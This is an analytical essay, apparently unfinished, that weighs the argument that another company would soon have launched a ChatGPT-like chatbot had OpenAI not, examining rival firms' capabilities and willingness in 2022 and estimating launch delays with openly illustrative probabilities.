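# Would another company have launched a chatbot anyway? The replaceability defence of the ChatGPT launch

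## The launch and the argument in its defence

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary prose. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released it on 30 November 2022. It spread faster than almost any earlier internet service, and within months some of the largest technology companies were releasing their own chatbots. Critics of the race that followed blame OpenAI for starting it. One reply is that another company would soon have launched a similar chatbot anyway, so OpenAI made little difference and deserves little blame.

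### What OpenAI released

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview" from which it hoped to learn the system's strengths and weaknesses. The company built it on a language model (a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next) from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early in 2022. OpenAI turned the model into a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, tuned the chatbot to score well by that model, and repeated the process several times. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT still gave plausible but false answers, could change its answer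 when a user rephrased the question, and sometimes complied with harmful requests.

OpenAI had been developing ChatGPT for most of a year. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led its creation, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that friends and family had been using it for a while before the public did. In August 2022 OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, and the excitement over it drew attention away from chat. But the first tuned versions of GPT-4 were unreliable and sometimes "pretty unhinged", and Schulman did not think them ready, whereas the weaker chatbot already behaved fairly well.

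According to techyes (2024), the team considered waiting so that it could launch ChatGPT with GPT-4. It also considered narrowing the product to a tool for meetings, writing or coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, says he made the decision to launch. Fast Company quotes him recalling that the rest of the company asked why he was making them launch something that was not ready. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, has said that he did not inform the board beforehand. Anyone assigning blame can therefore point to an identifiable decision, objections to it, and the option of waiting.

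ChatGPT had a million users in five days, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*. Its user count after two months is less certain. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) gave the now-famous estimate of 100 million in January 2023. The software developer Simon Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, traced that number to a firm that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. He put more trust in a press report of 30 million, which came from two people who knew the internal figures. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of a billion users in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

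Other companies responded quickly. Google declared a "code red" and released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. Microsoft agreed a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and began building the technology into Bing and Office, and Chinese companies hurried to build chatbots too. An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, says the release "probably pushed others to deployment". In the same article, Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, calls the competition "a race to the bottom".

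### The defence, premise by premise

A replaceability defence is the claim that an agent deserves little or no blame for an outcome because someone else would soon have brought it about. For the ChatGPT launch, the argument is roughly that another company would soon have launched a similar chatbot if OpenAI had not.

1. If OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT, a rival would have launched a comparable chatbot within months.
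2. The consequences would then have been about the same.
3. Nobody is much to blame for what would have happened anyway.

The defence depends heavily on what counts as a "comparable" chatbot. It has to be free, public, general-purpose and good enough to have had roughly the effects that ChatGPT had, so a research demo with a waiting list would not qualify. A substitute is a firm that would have launched such a chatbot in OpenAI's place. The usual candidates are Google, Meta, Character.AI (a start-up whose chatbots play characters) and Anthropic.

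The defence requires a rival that was both able and willing to launch a chatbot. TeamDay's *John Schulman* summarises an interview in which Schulman says that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. This supports the defence less than it seems to, because if companies could have built such a chatbot for years and none released one, something other than ability was holding them back. DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, had also trained a chatbot, Sparrow, on human feedback. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported at the time of the launch that DeepMind had decided against releasing Sparrow on security grounds. Testing the premise about rivals therefore requires examining each firm's intentions as well as its models, and then estimating how long a rival launch would have taken, since "within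 months" could mean three or eighteen.

Google released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT made Google hurry, that date is evidence of how fast Google could react to a launch, but only weak evidence of when it would have released a chatbot without one. The companies may each have been holding back partly because the others were. If so, the first launch removed the others' reason to wait, and the speed with which they followed supports the charge against OpenAI at least as much as the defence.

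The premise about consequences needs separate evidence about what the earlier date changed. If another company had been ready to launch a chatbot the following summer, it might have faced a different public, started with a stronger model, or had more to lose from embarrassing answers.

The premise about blame is a moral claim, so company history alone cannot establish it. It partly concerns causation. On the but-for test, an act causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have occurred without the act, so the launch might fail the test if another company would have launched a chatbot anyway. Philosophers have long distrusted the test in cases of preemption, in which one cause brings about an outcome before a backup can do so. Preemption differs from overdetermination, in which two causes operate together and each would have been enough alone, as if two companies had launched on the same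 morning. Settling the question of causation would still leave open whether near-inevitability reduces blame, and whether the company that goes first takes on a responsibility that followers do not have.

### How much the defence claims

The claim that "someone else would have done it" has stronger and weaker versions. The strongest is that OpenAI made no difference. Taken literally, this is false if another company would have launched even slightly later, because a world that gets a mass-market chatbot in November 2022 differs from one that gets it in June 2023. It can only mean that the difference was too small to matter.

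A more careful defender says that OpenAI only hastened the outcome, making it happen earlier than it otherwise would have. This defender concedes that OpenAI must answer for the lost months, and the dispute is then about how much those months mattered.

The most modest claim is that the launch made a real difference but OpenAI is excused, for instance because it had good reason to think a rival was about to go first. On this version, what the leaders believed in November 2022 matters more than what would have happened otherwise. They could have been wrong about Google and still have a decent excuse. Their expectations are hard to pin down, though. Brockman told Stratechery that he expected GPT-4 to take off and was surprised that people wanted GPT-3.5; OpenAI had been paying some 200 testers to use the chatbot before release. Altman, in TIME's *The Leadership Brief*, said he was less surprised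 by the reaction than it might have looked from outside. If the company expected a modest demo, it can hardly have reasoned at the time that somebody else would otherwise set off the boom, and would have come to that argument only later.

Defenders can easily shift between these claims. A defender says that the launch made no difference, then responds to the objection that months matter by saying that it changed only the date. The defender still treats the launch as fully excused, although that conclusion rested on the first claim.

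The defence can also be read as either a justification or an excuse. A justification is a reason to think the act was right, or at least permissible. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but argues that the agent deserves less blame. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* discusses a remark that Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, made about arms exports in July 2002: if Britain stopped, "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Blair was offering a justification for Britain to carry on. The article replies that even a threat of death only mitigates a terrible act and does not make it right, and that people who merely had willing replacements have even less in their favour. If three young men come across an old man and one is set on robbing him, another who robs him instead is not blameless.

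The robbery example is persuasive partly because robbery is wrong whoever does it, and releasing a chatbot is not obviously wrong in that way. The complaint against OpenAI is mostly about the launch's effects, above all on what other companies then did, so it is fair to ask whether those effects would have happened anyway. The article is also too quick to say that no theory which judges acts by their consequences could accept the argument. Most such theories compare an act with the alternatives open to the agent. If the rest of the world would have turned out the same, launching was no worse than holding back, and replaceability would be a justification. But saying that another company would have launched a chatbot "probably, within a year or so" falls far short of showing that the rest of the world would have turned out the same.

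### Who has said it

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the techniques behind systems like ChatGPT, gave the general form of the argument in May 2023, when he left Google and spoke of his regrets. Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn’t done it, somebody else would have". He was talking about his life's work as a researcher, not a company's decision to release a product. He called the argument an excuse, and nothing in the remark suggests that he thought it justified the work.

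Although OpenAI's leaders have often spoken about the launch, none of them seems to have defended it publicly on the ground that another firm would have done it, though such a remark may exist in an interview. They have mostly offered justifications for the launch. In the launch post, OpenAI described ChatGPT as a step in "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing early systems and applying the lessons to stronger ones. Brockman wrote that December, in a post quoted in the overview *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, of "shipping early & often" in order to learn from real use. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the company had wanted to show people something important about the future and to make its models better and safer. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman on OpenAI a decade after its launch* reports that by December 2025 he was describing iterative deployment as a contentious idea that had become the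 industry's norm.

This line of defence is hard to combine with replaceability. If the early release taught the company and the public something valuable, it made a difference, and OpenAI cannot take credit for the lessons while saying the race was coming anyway. Altman has sometimes sounded as if he thinks the launch did change something. In June 2023 he told an audience in New Delhi that he lost most sleep over the hypothetical idea that "we already have done something really bad by launching ChatGPT", according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman says he worries making ChatGPT was 'something really bad'*.

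The closest thing to the defence is a report about OpenAI's motive. Willison, summarising press coverage from early 2023, wrote that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. If that is accurate, people at OpenAI believed something close to the defence's premise about rivals. But a company that hurries to avoid being upstaged evidently thinks it matters who goes first, at least to itself. Altman has since rejected the general idea that competition justifies carelessness. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him in September 2026 saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", though he was discussing frontier AI development in general, not the events of 2022.

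### Had OpenAI done what instead?

The first premise is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if some fact had been different. "If OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT" is incomplete because it does not specify what OpenAI would have done instead. One has to choose a baseline, the alternative history to compare with the actual one, before looking at evidence about rivals. Otherwise a defender can assume a short delay when arguing that little changed and a long delay when arguing that other firms would have stepped in.

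The smallest change to what happened is that OpenAI releases nothing in November 2022 but still releases GPT-4 on schedule in March 2023. This is close to an option the team discussed and rejected. It also fits Brockman's account to Stratechery that GPT-4 was the release that mattered and that OpenAI launched ChatGPT first to have tested infrastructure ready for it. In this scenario, the public probably gets a better chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT's actual launch. This is about the strongest support available for the claim that the launch changed only the date.

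However, the replacement would also have come from OpenAI. A company accused of starting a race cannot show that the race was beyond its control by citing its own plans for the spring, which are not evidence of what Google or Meta intended. The March release does support a narrower point, that the November decision alone may have mattered little, but this moves the blame from that decision to the company's wider plan. Even the narrower point assumes that the GPT-4 chatbot would have been free and public, since otherwise it would not have been comparable. It also assumes that the launch would have gone ahead without the experience of November, when, as Brockman recalls, demand broke one system after another and the login page became a major bottleneck.

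Suppose instead that OpenAI offers the public no chatbot for a year, on GPT-3.5 or on GPT-4. This is the fair test of a defence that appeals to other firms, because a substitute has to come from somewhere else. The scenario also has to specify whether OpenAI keeps selling outside developers access to its models. Schulman told Patel that a developer able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT, though it would have taken several rounds of work. Putting a chat interface on another model that OpenAI had released shortly before would also have come fairly close. If OpenAI keeps selling that access, the substitute might come from a start-up using an OpenAI model, and "another company would have done it" would be only partly true.

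The largest change is to remove OpenAI altogether. This also removes GPT-3, the developer access and the instruction-following models that preceded ChatGPT. It changes the rivals too, since former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. This baseline suits someone who wants to know whether the company's existence was good for the world, and it is closer to what Hinton had in mind when he spoke of a life's work. It is a poor fit for a complaint about one decision in autumn 2022, and any estimate of what would have happened without OpenAI is close to guesswork.

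The main test is therefore the scenario in which OpenAI releases no chatbot for a year but gives developers the same access as before. The result depends on what Google, Meta, Character.AI and Anthropic had built by November 2022, and on what was stopping them from releasing it.

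## Which rivals could have launched, and which would have

A company was able to take OpenAI's place if, by November 2022, it had a strong enough language model and a way of tuning it for conversation, so that it could have built a comparable chatbot within a few months. It was willing if its leaders would have released that chatbot to the general public without waiting for someone else to go first. Ability is much easier to establish than willingness, because the companies had published research and shown demonstrations. Launches after ChatGPT are weak evidence of willingness, and so are the recollections of leaders, who have their companies to represent. The best evidence, though there is little of it, is what the companies published and released before that date, when nobody knew how the public would react.

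### Google

Google had been building chatbots for years. According to The Decoder, its chatbot Meena could hold a credible conversation by the end of 2020. A later model, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), became famous in June 2022, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed it was sentient. eWeek's *Google's Hassabis* reports that DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has since said laboratories had capabilities similar to ChatGPT's before OpenAI turned them into a product.

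The public saw very little of this. Google offered LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, which it was extending to New Zealand in October 2022. People there had to register their interest and wait for a gradual rollout. The app offered three small demonstrations. In one, the user named a place and LaMDA suggested imaginative ways to explore it. In another, LaMDA broke a goal into subtasks. The third was a conversation about dogs, which Google had designed to stay on dogs even if the user tried to change the subject. Google (2022) warned that the demonstrations "aren't finished products". After testing LaMDA internally for a year, Google had asked product experts to attack it, and they found further harmful outputs. LaMDA could stereotype people by gender or background, and it sometimes failed to answer because it could not tell a harmless prompt from a hostile one. Google had added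 filters, which it said reduced the risk without eliminating it.

Google described outside feedback as the most helpful next step for LaMDA, so a defender of OpenAI can fairly say that it was moving towards the public. But in October Google was testing whether LaMDA could keep talking about dogs, so it was very unlikely to be about to release a free, general-purpose chatbot.

DeepMind was no closer to launching Sparrow, whose release it had postponed in September 2022, according to EMARKETER's *Google's DeepMind might release ChatGPT competitor Sparrow this year*. In January 2023, when ChatGPT was already a sensation, Hassabis said only that Sparrow might get a private beta (a trial for selected users) that year, The Independent reported. In March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) described a wider release as still to come. Since DeepMind went no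 further than this after ChatGPT's success, it probably would not have gone further if ChatGPT had never launched.

Google's executives explained their caution at a staff meeting in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. An employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had already had LaMDA for a while. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, answered that giving people wrong information carried more "reputational risk" for Google, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". But Dean also said, according to Entrepreneur, that "we are absolutely looking to get these things out into real products".

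Dean probably meant both things. The defence depends on what would have ended Google's caution if ChatGPT had not existed. Worry about reputation fades once the public is used to chatbots that make things up, and ChatGPT got the public used to them. Google may also have had a commercial reason to wait. Mollman (2023), in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, points out that Google had much more to lose than anyone else if people began asking chatbots their questions. Such a company has little reason to launch a chatbot first, but a strong reason to hurry once somebody else has.

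Google's leaders may also not have realised how much demand there was. In an early 2023 interview with a Swiss newspaper, Hassabis said that the reaction of ChatGPT's users had surprised him (Fulterer 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). He knew systems of this kind and had not expected one to go viral. He also distinguished a chatbot meant to entertain, where errors do not matter much, from one that people might ask for medical advice. A company whose leaders expect a modest audience and a serious risk of harm has little reason to hurry a launch.

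Bard's launch fits this picture. In February 2023 Google released a video in which Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell sharply. At a staff meeting on 2 March an employee said that launching AI seemed like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected the premise and replied that Google had been working on AI for a long time. Mollman reports that Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, stressed that the chatbot had not launched yet. When Bard opened later that month, Google admitted people in the United States and Britain from a waiting list, so even then it was not quite a comparable chatbot. Pichai compared it to a "souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars and said that Google was using a lightweight model, according to Fortune (2023). Bard is therefore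 a poor guide even to Google's ability, since the company apparently chose not to release its best model.

Pichai gave his fullest account in October 2025, at the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. "In a different world", he said, "we would have probably launched our chatbot maybe a few months down the line". This is the closest thing to direct testimony for the defence's premise about rivals, and it comes from the man who would have made the decision. But NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* also quotes him as saying next that Google had not got the chatbot to a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product". It still had many problems, and he thought releasing it then would have been risky. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that he again mentioned the greater risk to Google's reputation.

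Pichai added that ChatGPT's launch had excited him because he "knew the window had shifted". That remark weakens the first one. If Google was waiting partly for people to be comfortable with such a product, and ChatGPT made them comfortable, then without ChatGPT Google would have kept waiting. "A few months" may be a fair estimate of how long the engineers still needed, but it is less convincing as an estimate of when the company would have launched. Pichai was also speaking three years later, just after his host had reminded the audience that a small company in San Francisco had overtaken Google, and any chief executive in that position would want to say that his own product had been nearly ready.

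Lemoine goes further than Pichai: he thinks OpenAI did not change Google's course at all. He told Futurism that Google had been "on the verge of releasing something in the fall of 2022" but dropped it, partly because of safety concerns he had raised. However, Google had dismissed him in July 2022, so he was not there when it made that autumn's decisions. If he is right, Google had something it could have released and decided against releasing it before ChatGPT appeared.

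### Anthropic

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had roughly 50 employees and was little more than a year old, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided not to release the chatbot and continued internal safety tests. He explained in 2024 that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said. "But it's not totally clear-cut."

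Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The comparison is reasonable for a product launch, because a company that holds back gives up customers and investment, and benefits from a slower race only if the others hold back too.

He told the story again in February 2026, on a podcast hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. He said that Anthropic and "a couple of other companies" could see how powerful the models were, and that Anthropic worried a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build the systems safely. When somebody else launched, Anthropic concluded that the race had begun anyway and that it could now release its own model. NDTV quotes him as saying that "probably the world gained a few months" and reports that he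 thinks Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

These accounts match what Anthropic said at the time. In March 2023 it wrote that it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller. The accounts also make a company that markets itself as cautious look good, and a sceptic might suspect that a firm of 50 people could not have served millions of users anyway. Fear of a race still seems to have been a real reason for holding Claude back, though perhaps not the only one.

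If Anthropic felt free to launch only because another company already had, it is a very bad candidate for a substitute. In that case, it was holding back only while others did, and ChatGPT's launch ended that restraint. Claude's release in March 2023 is therefore not evidence of what Anthropic would have done by itself. Even then, Anthropic offered Claude mainly to businesses and developers, and it opened a free public website only in July 2023. Google's restraint was less clearly of this kind, since its stated worries were about its own product and name. Whether OpenAI did anything wrong by breaking such a restraint is a separate question.

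An unreleased product can still influence competitors. In 2023 some people in the AI safety community wondered whether OpenAI staff had seen or heard about Claude and built ChatGPT in response. The person who suggested it put the chance at only about 30%. OpenAI had been working on its chatbot for most of a year, so it had probably started before Anthropic finished training Claude, and Claude is unlikely to have been the original inspiration. Claude could more easily have affected the timing, by leading OpenAI to think that Anthropic was about to launch first, when Anthropic had in fact decided to wait.

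### Meta

Meta was more willing than Google or Anthropic to let the public try an unfinished chatbot, but its chatbot was worse. It released BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT. The system had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and it could search the internet and remember earlier conversations. Meta put it on a public web page and published the code and the model, as the technical report *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes, although only approved researchers could get the largest version.

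Any adult in the United States could use Meta's BlenderBot 3 demonstration for free, after acknowledging that it was for research and entertainment and agreeing not to provoke the chatbot into offensive remarks. It still made some, and within days Meyer reported on its occasional antisemitism and Meta's defence of the launch in *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'* (2022). In that defence, Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, wrote that Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations, and that the users who gave feedback had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate and 1.36% as nonsensical. She argued in Meta's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that public demonstrations were needed to bridge "the clear gap that exists today before such systems can be productionized".

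BlenderBot 3 came closer to ChatGPT in access than anything Google had offered. It was free and open to the public in one large country, and people could talk to it about almost anything. Yet it did not set off a race, probably because it was not good enough. In Meta's tests, people's overall ratings were 31% better than for its predecessor. It was also more up to date than GPT-3, the older OpenAI model, on topical questions 82% of the time, but a chatbot that can search the web should win that comparison. Neither result put it close to a tuned version of GPT-3.5. Pineau's remark about a "clear gap" was an admission that Meta did not yet have a product.

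Meta tried again in mid-November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT, with Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. Meta offered it to the public as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific articles. Scientists soon found that it produced confident nonsense, with invented references, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days. The release confirms that Meta was willing to put language models in front of the public. Its failure also gave Meta a fresh reason to be careful, and must have looked to Google's executives like exactly what they feared.

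In January 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an online audience that ChatGPT's techniques were not particularly innovative, and that Google, Meta and half a dozen start-ups had very similar technology. People often take this as evidence that OpenAI was replaceable. He was probably right about the techniques, which other laboratories had also published on. But a company could have similar technology without having a comparable chatbot, as Meta's own recent products had shown, and LeCun had an obvious interest in playing down a competitor's success. He also said that Google and Meta had a lot to lose by releasing systems that make things up, which is a good explanation of why they had not launched but is not evidence that they were about to.

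Meta introduced a general assistant in its messaging apps in September 2023. By then every large technology company was under pressure to have one, so the date is no evidence that Meta would have released one without ChatGPT.

### Character.AI

Character.AI was willing to launch a chatbot, and did so more than two months before ChatGPT. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on chatbots at Google before leaving in 2021. They opened a free public beta in September 2022, using a model the company had trained itself.

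The choice of product let a small company launch early without first solving the problem that worried Google. Users talked to characters, such as celebrities, fictional figures or personalities written by other users, and the site reminded them that everything the characters said was made up. Under Hassabis's distinction between entertainment and advice, this counts as harmless entertainment. People don't much mind if a chatbot playing Napoleon gets a date wrong, but the same mistake is a defect in an assistant they use for homework or work.

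Character.AI helps the defence in one way, because it shows that even while Google kept LaMDA inside the company, a few people who knew how to build such a system could leave and, with enough money, release one themselves. A defender might reasonably expect more such departures in 2023 if the large companies had kept waiting.

Character.AI's launch is awkward for the defence in another way. The public had a free and fluent chatbot from September 2022, but no race followed, and Google declared its emergency over ChatGPT instead. Starting a race evidently took something more specific than a chatbot that anyone could use, presumably a general assistant that could write an essay, explain an idea or correct a piece of code. Character.AI's founders had the skill to make one, but they had chosen to make something else, and nothing the company had released by November suggested that it was about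 to switch.

### Microsoft and the start-ups

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, at first for a limited number of users. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, which Microsoft identified the following month as a version of GPT-4. Microsoft had the customers, the money and the desire to embarrass Google, but it relied on OpenAI for the model, so the Bing chatbot should not count as a rival launch.

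If OpenAI had held back its own chatbot but kept supplying other firms, Microsoft might well have launched its Bing chatbot anyway. That may be the most likely way the public would have got something like ChatGPT in 2023. But OpenAI would have provided the essential part, knowing what Microsoft intended to do with it.

Much the same is true of many of the start-ups. Within a month of ChatGPT's launch, Perplexity and You.com had released search services that answered questions in conversational prose. This shows how quickly a small team could build one once ChatGPT had shown that people wanted it. But Perplexity built its first version on OpenAI's models.

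The behaviour of start-ups before November 2022 is more informative. In a Forbes interview reproduced by the Independent Directors Databank, Altman says that the base model for ChatGPT had been available to developers for about ten months. He has also said that he expected one of them to build a chatbot on it, because OpenAI kept telling people that conversation was the natural way to use these models, but nobody quite did. This is fairly strong evidence that no start-up was about to launch a comparable chatbot.

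OpenAI's rules partly explain why outside developers had not already launched a successful chatbot. For a long time, those rules barred developers from building many of the more interesting kinds, so the lack of such a chatbot is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be that nobody else would have launched one. Had OpenAI relaxed the rules and held back its own product, some developer might have succeeded in 2023. But according to Brockman, even OpenAI's own team was unsure whether ChatGPT was worth launching, so it is not surprising that outsiders had missed the opportunity.

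### Who else had RLHF

How many companies could have built a comparable chatbot depends partly on how much RLHF, or training on people's ratings, contributed to ChatGPT. In early 2023, people concerned about AI safety argued about this online, because some of them had worked on RLHF hoping to make models safer and wondered whether they had helped start a race.

One critic argued that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In the long gap between the two, the critic added, Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on advancing AI to set up its own RLHF pipeline, the staff and software needed to use the method. The critic thought Anthropic should not count as an independent case because it was largely the same people. That point has some merit. According to Perrigo, Amodei and six senior colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic, and seven more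 OpenAI employees soon joined them.

Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI, disagreed. He doubted that nobody else would have adopted the method. If other companies had not used it, he thought, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well, and he expected that training a model to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. The critic later offered Bing's chatbot as a counterexample. It had behaved so erratically that the critic thought it was not a viable product, and one outside observer had guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The example is weak evidence because it relies on that guess.

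The other companies' work partly supports both the critic and Christiano. The critic's count leaves out DeepMind, which had trained Sparrow by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) before ChatGPT came out. The critic could answer that Geoffrey Irving, one of the senior researchers behind Sparrow, had worked at OpenAI too. Meta's BlenderBot 3 instead used a method called Director, in which a language model proposes the words of a reply and a classifier trained on people's feedback has to rate them as good. Meta reported that Director did better in its tests than learning from rewards. So Meta was looking for an alternative to RLHF, as Christiano would have predicted, and thought it had found one. The chatbot was still poor, but its underlying model was also weaker than GPT-3.5, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the model was the cause.

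The critic's reason for discounting Anthropic depends on the baseline. If the question is whether anyone would have developed RLHF in a world without OpenAI, it makes sense to leave out a company founded by former OpenAI employees. But the ChatGPT defence concerns a decision in November 2022. By then those employees had left and had trained Claude, so their past at OpenAI made no difference to what Anthropic could do.

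Christiano's reply supports OpenAI's defence less than it may appear to. He was defending research on RLHF, including his own, against the charge that it had made ChatGPT possible. He argued in part that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built something equally good without RLHF, and that the public would probably have discovered what language models could do when GPT-4 came out. Both arguments are about OpenAI, so they suggest that RLHF was replaceable there but leave open whether another company would have launched a chatbot if OpenAI had not.

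### How likely any of them was to move

The defence has good evidence that rivals could have launched a chatbot, but weaker evidence that they would have. Anthropic had a chatbot that its staff found astonishing, and Google had LaMDA and Sparrow and the resources to improve both. However, there is no proof that any rival was preparing, before 30 November 2022, to release a free general assistant to the public, and the two best placed to do so had each recently decided against releasing what they had.

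A defender can reply that they don't need to say which company would have launched a chatbot, since only one had to. A substitute could have been likely even if no single company was likely to launch one. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each of four companies had a 30% chance of launching a comparable chatbot within a year, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would launch is about 76% (one minus 0.7 to the fourth power).

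However, the decisions were not independent. Anthropic was waiting to see whether someone else would go first. Google feared a public reaction that would have been milder after another company's launch, and Meta had to consider its experience with Galactica. If all four had been waiting for the same signal, the chance of at least one launch would be much closer to 30% than to 76%. The actual chance was presumably somewhere in between, because Character.AI's founders had already shown that not everyone was waiting, and Google was gradually letting more people try LaMDA.

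Google therefore remains the most plausible independent substitute. It had the model and the money, it was expanding its public trials, and its chief executive says it would have launched. It is unclear when Google would have launched, or whether it would have released an open, general-purpose chatbot or another carefully restricted demonstration.

| Company | What it had by November 2022 | What the public could use by then | Able to launch a comparable chatbot? | Willing to go first? | Later launch |
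|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, with DeepMind | LaMDA and Sparrow | Three narrow LaMDA demonstrations, by registration | Probably, with more work | Doubtful: worried about errors and its reputation | Bard, March 2023, with a waiting list |
| Anthropic | An early Claude | Nothing | Yes, though serving millions of users might have been hard | No: feared starting a race | Claude, March 2023; free public website, July 2023 |
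| Meta | BlenderBot 3 and Galactica | BlenderBot 3, for adults in the United States; Galactica, for three days | Probably not yet | Yes for research demonstrations, less clearly for a product | Meta AI, September 2023 |
| Character.AI | Its own conversational model | A free public beta, from September 2022 | Probably | Yes, but for entertainment | Had already launched |
| Microsoft | Access to OpenAI's models | No comparable chatbot | Only with OpenAI's model | Probably | Bing chatbot, February 2023 |
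| Start-ups using OpenAI's models | About ten months' access to the base model | No comparable chatbot | Only with OpenAI's model and permission | Some, once ChatGPT had shown the demand | Perplexity and others, from December 2022 |

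## How long the wait would have been

Estimating the delay requires a rate for each rival, meaning the chance that it would have launched a comparable chatbot in a given month if nobody had launched one by then. Together, the rates give the average wait and the chance of a wait too long to call "within months". The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends on the rates, and good ones are much harder to find.

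### A worked example

Suppose OpenAI had kept its chatbots from the public. In each month after November 2022, Google has an 8% chance of launching one independently, Meta and Character.AI together have 5%, Anthropic has 3%, and the start-ups together have 5%. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Google's chance is the highest because it was the most plausible substitute.

If the firms decide independently, the chance that none of them launches in a given month is 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.805, so the chance that at least one launches is about 19%. Adding the four figures gives 21%, which is slightly too high because it counts a month with two launches twice.

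If that chance stays the same every month, the average wait is one divided by 0.19, or about five months. The chance of no launch within six months is 0.805 to the sixth power, about 27%, and the chance of none within a year is about 7%. A launch within four months is more likely than not, even though the average wait is about five, because a few very long waits pull the average up.

These results support the defence fairly well. But halving every input lowers the combined chance to about 10% a month, doubles the average wait to about ten months, and raises the chance of no launch within six months to about 53%. The expected date of a rival's chatbot moves from around the end of April 2023 to around the end of September. There is very little evidence to show whether Google's chance was 8% or 4%.

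The example also assumes constant rates. They would probably have risen, since models were getting stronger and cheaper to run. Rising rates would make a wait of two or three years unlikely but make less difference to the first six months, which matter most to the defence that another company would have launched a chatbot within months.

### Launches that ChatGPT provoked

The easiest mistake in estimating the rates is to base them on rivals' launches after ChatGPT came out. Google and Anthropic both released chatbots in March 2023, but they were reacting to ChatGPT, so those dates can't be used to estimate the chance of an independent launch. Treating them as two independent launches in four months would give an average wait of two months.

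The period before ChatGPT is a better source. Google had a chatbot that could hold a credible conversation by the end of 2020, but it released nothing comparable to ChatGPT in the next 23 months. If Google's chance of releasing one had been 8% each month, the probability of no release in that time would have been only about 15%. At 4% a month, it would have been about 39%. The lack of a release fits the lower figure better, though it doesn't rule out the higher one. The early months should count for less, because Google's 2020 model was much weaker than ChatGPT, and its monthly chance of a release may have been rising by late 2022.

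The same arithmetic can test Pichai's recollection that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later. A wait of about four months implies about a 25% chance of a launch each month. If the chance had been that high all along, the probability of 23 months without a launch would have been about one in 750. So if Pichai is right, something must have raised the chance shortly before November 2022, and a defender should be able to say what it was. The best candidate is the wider public trial of LaMDA.

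The lack of an earlier launch is weaker evidence about the other firms than about Google. Start-ups had been able to use the base model behind ChatGPT for about ten months without producing a successful chatbot, but even if the chance of one appearing was 5% a month, there was a 60% chance that none would appear in that time. Anthropic had finished training its first Claude only that summer. The record before the launch therefore only slightly limits estimates of Google's launch rate and barely limits those for the others, which is a good reason to give a range of delays rather than a single figure.

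### Firms that waited for one another

The worked example treats the firms' decisions as independent, which they were not if there was mutual restraint. A firm waiting for the others might be quite likely to launch once another firm has, but very unlikely to launch first. The calculation should include only the chance of launching first, because the wait ends when any firm releases a comparable chatbot.

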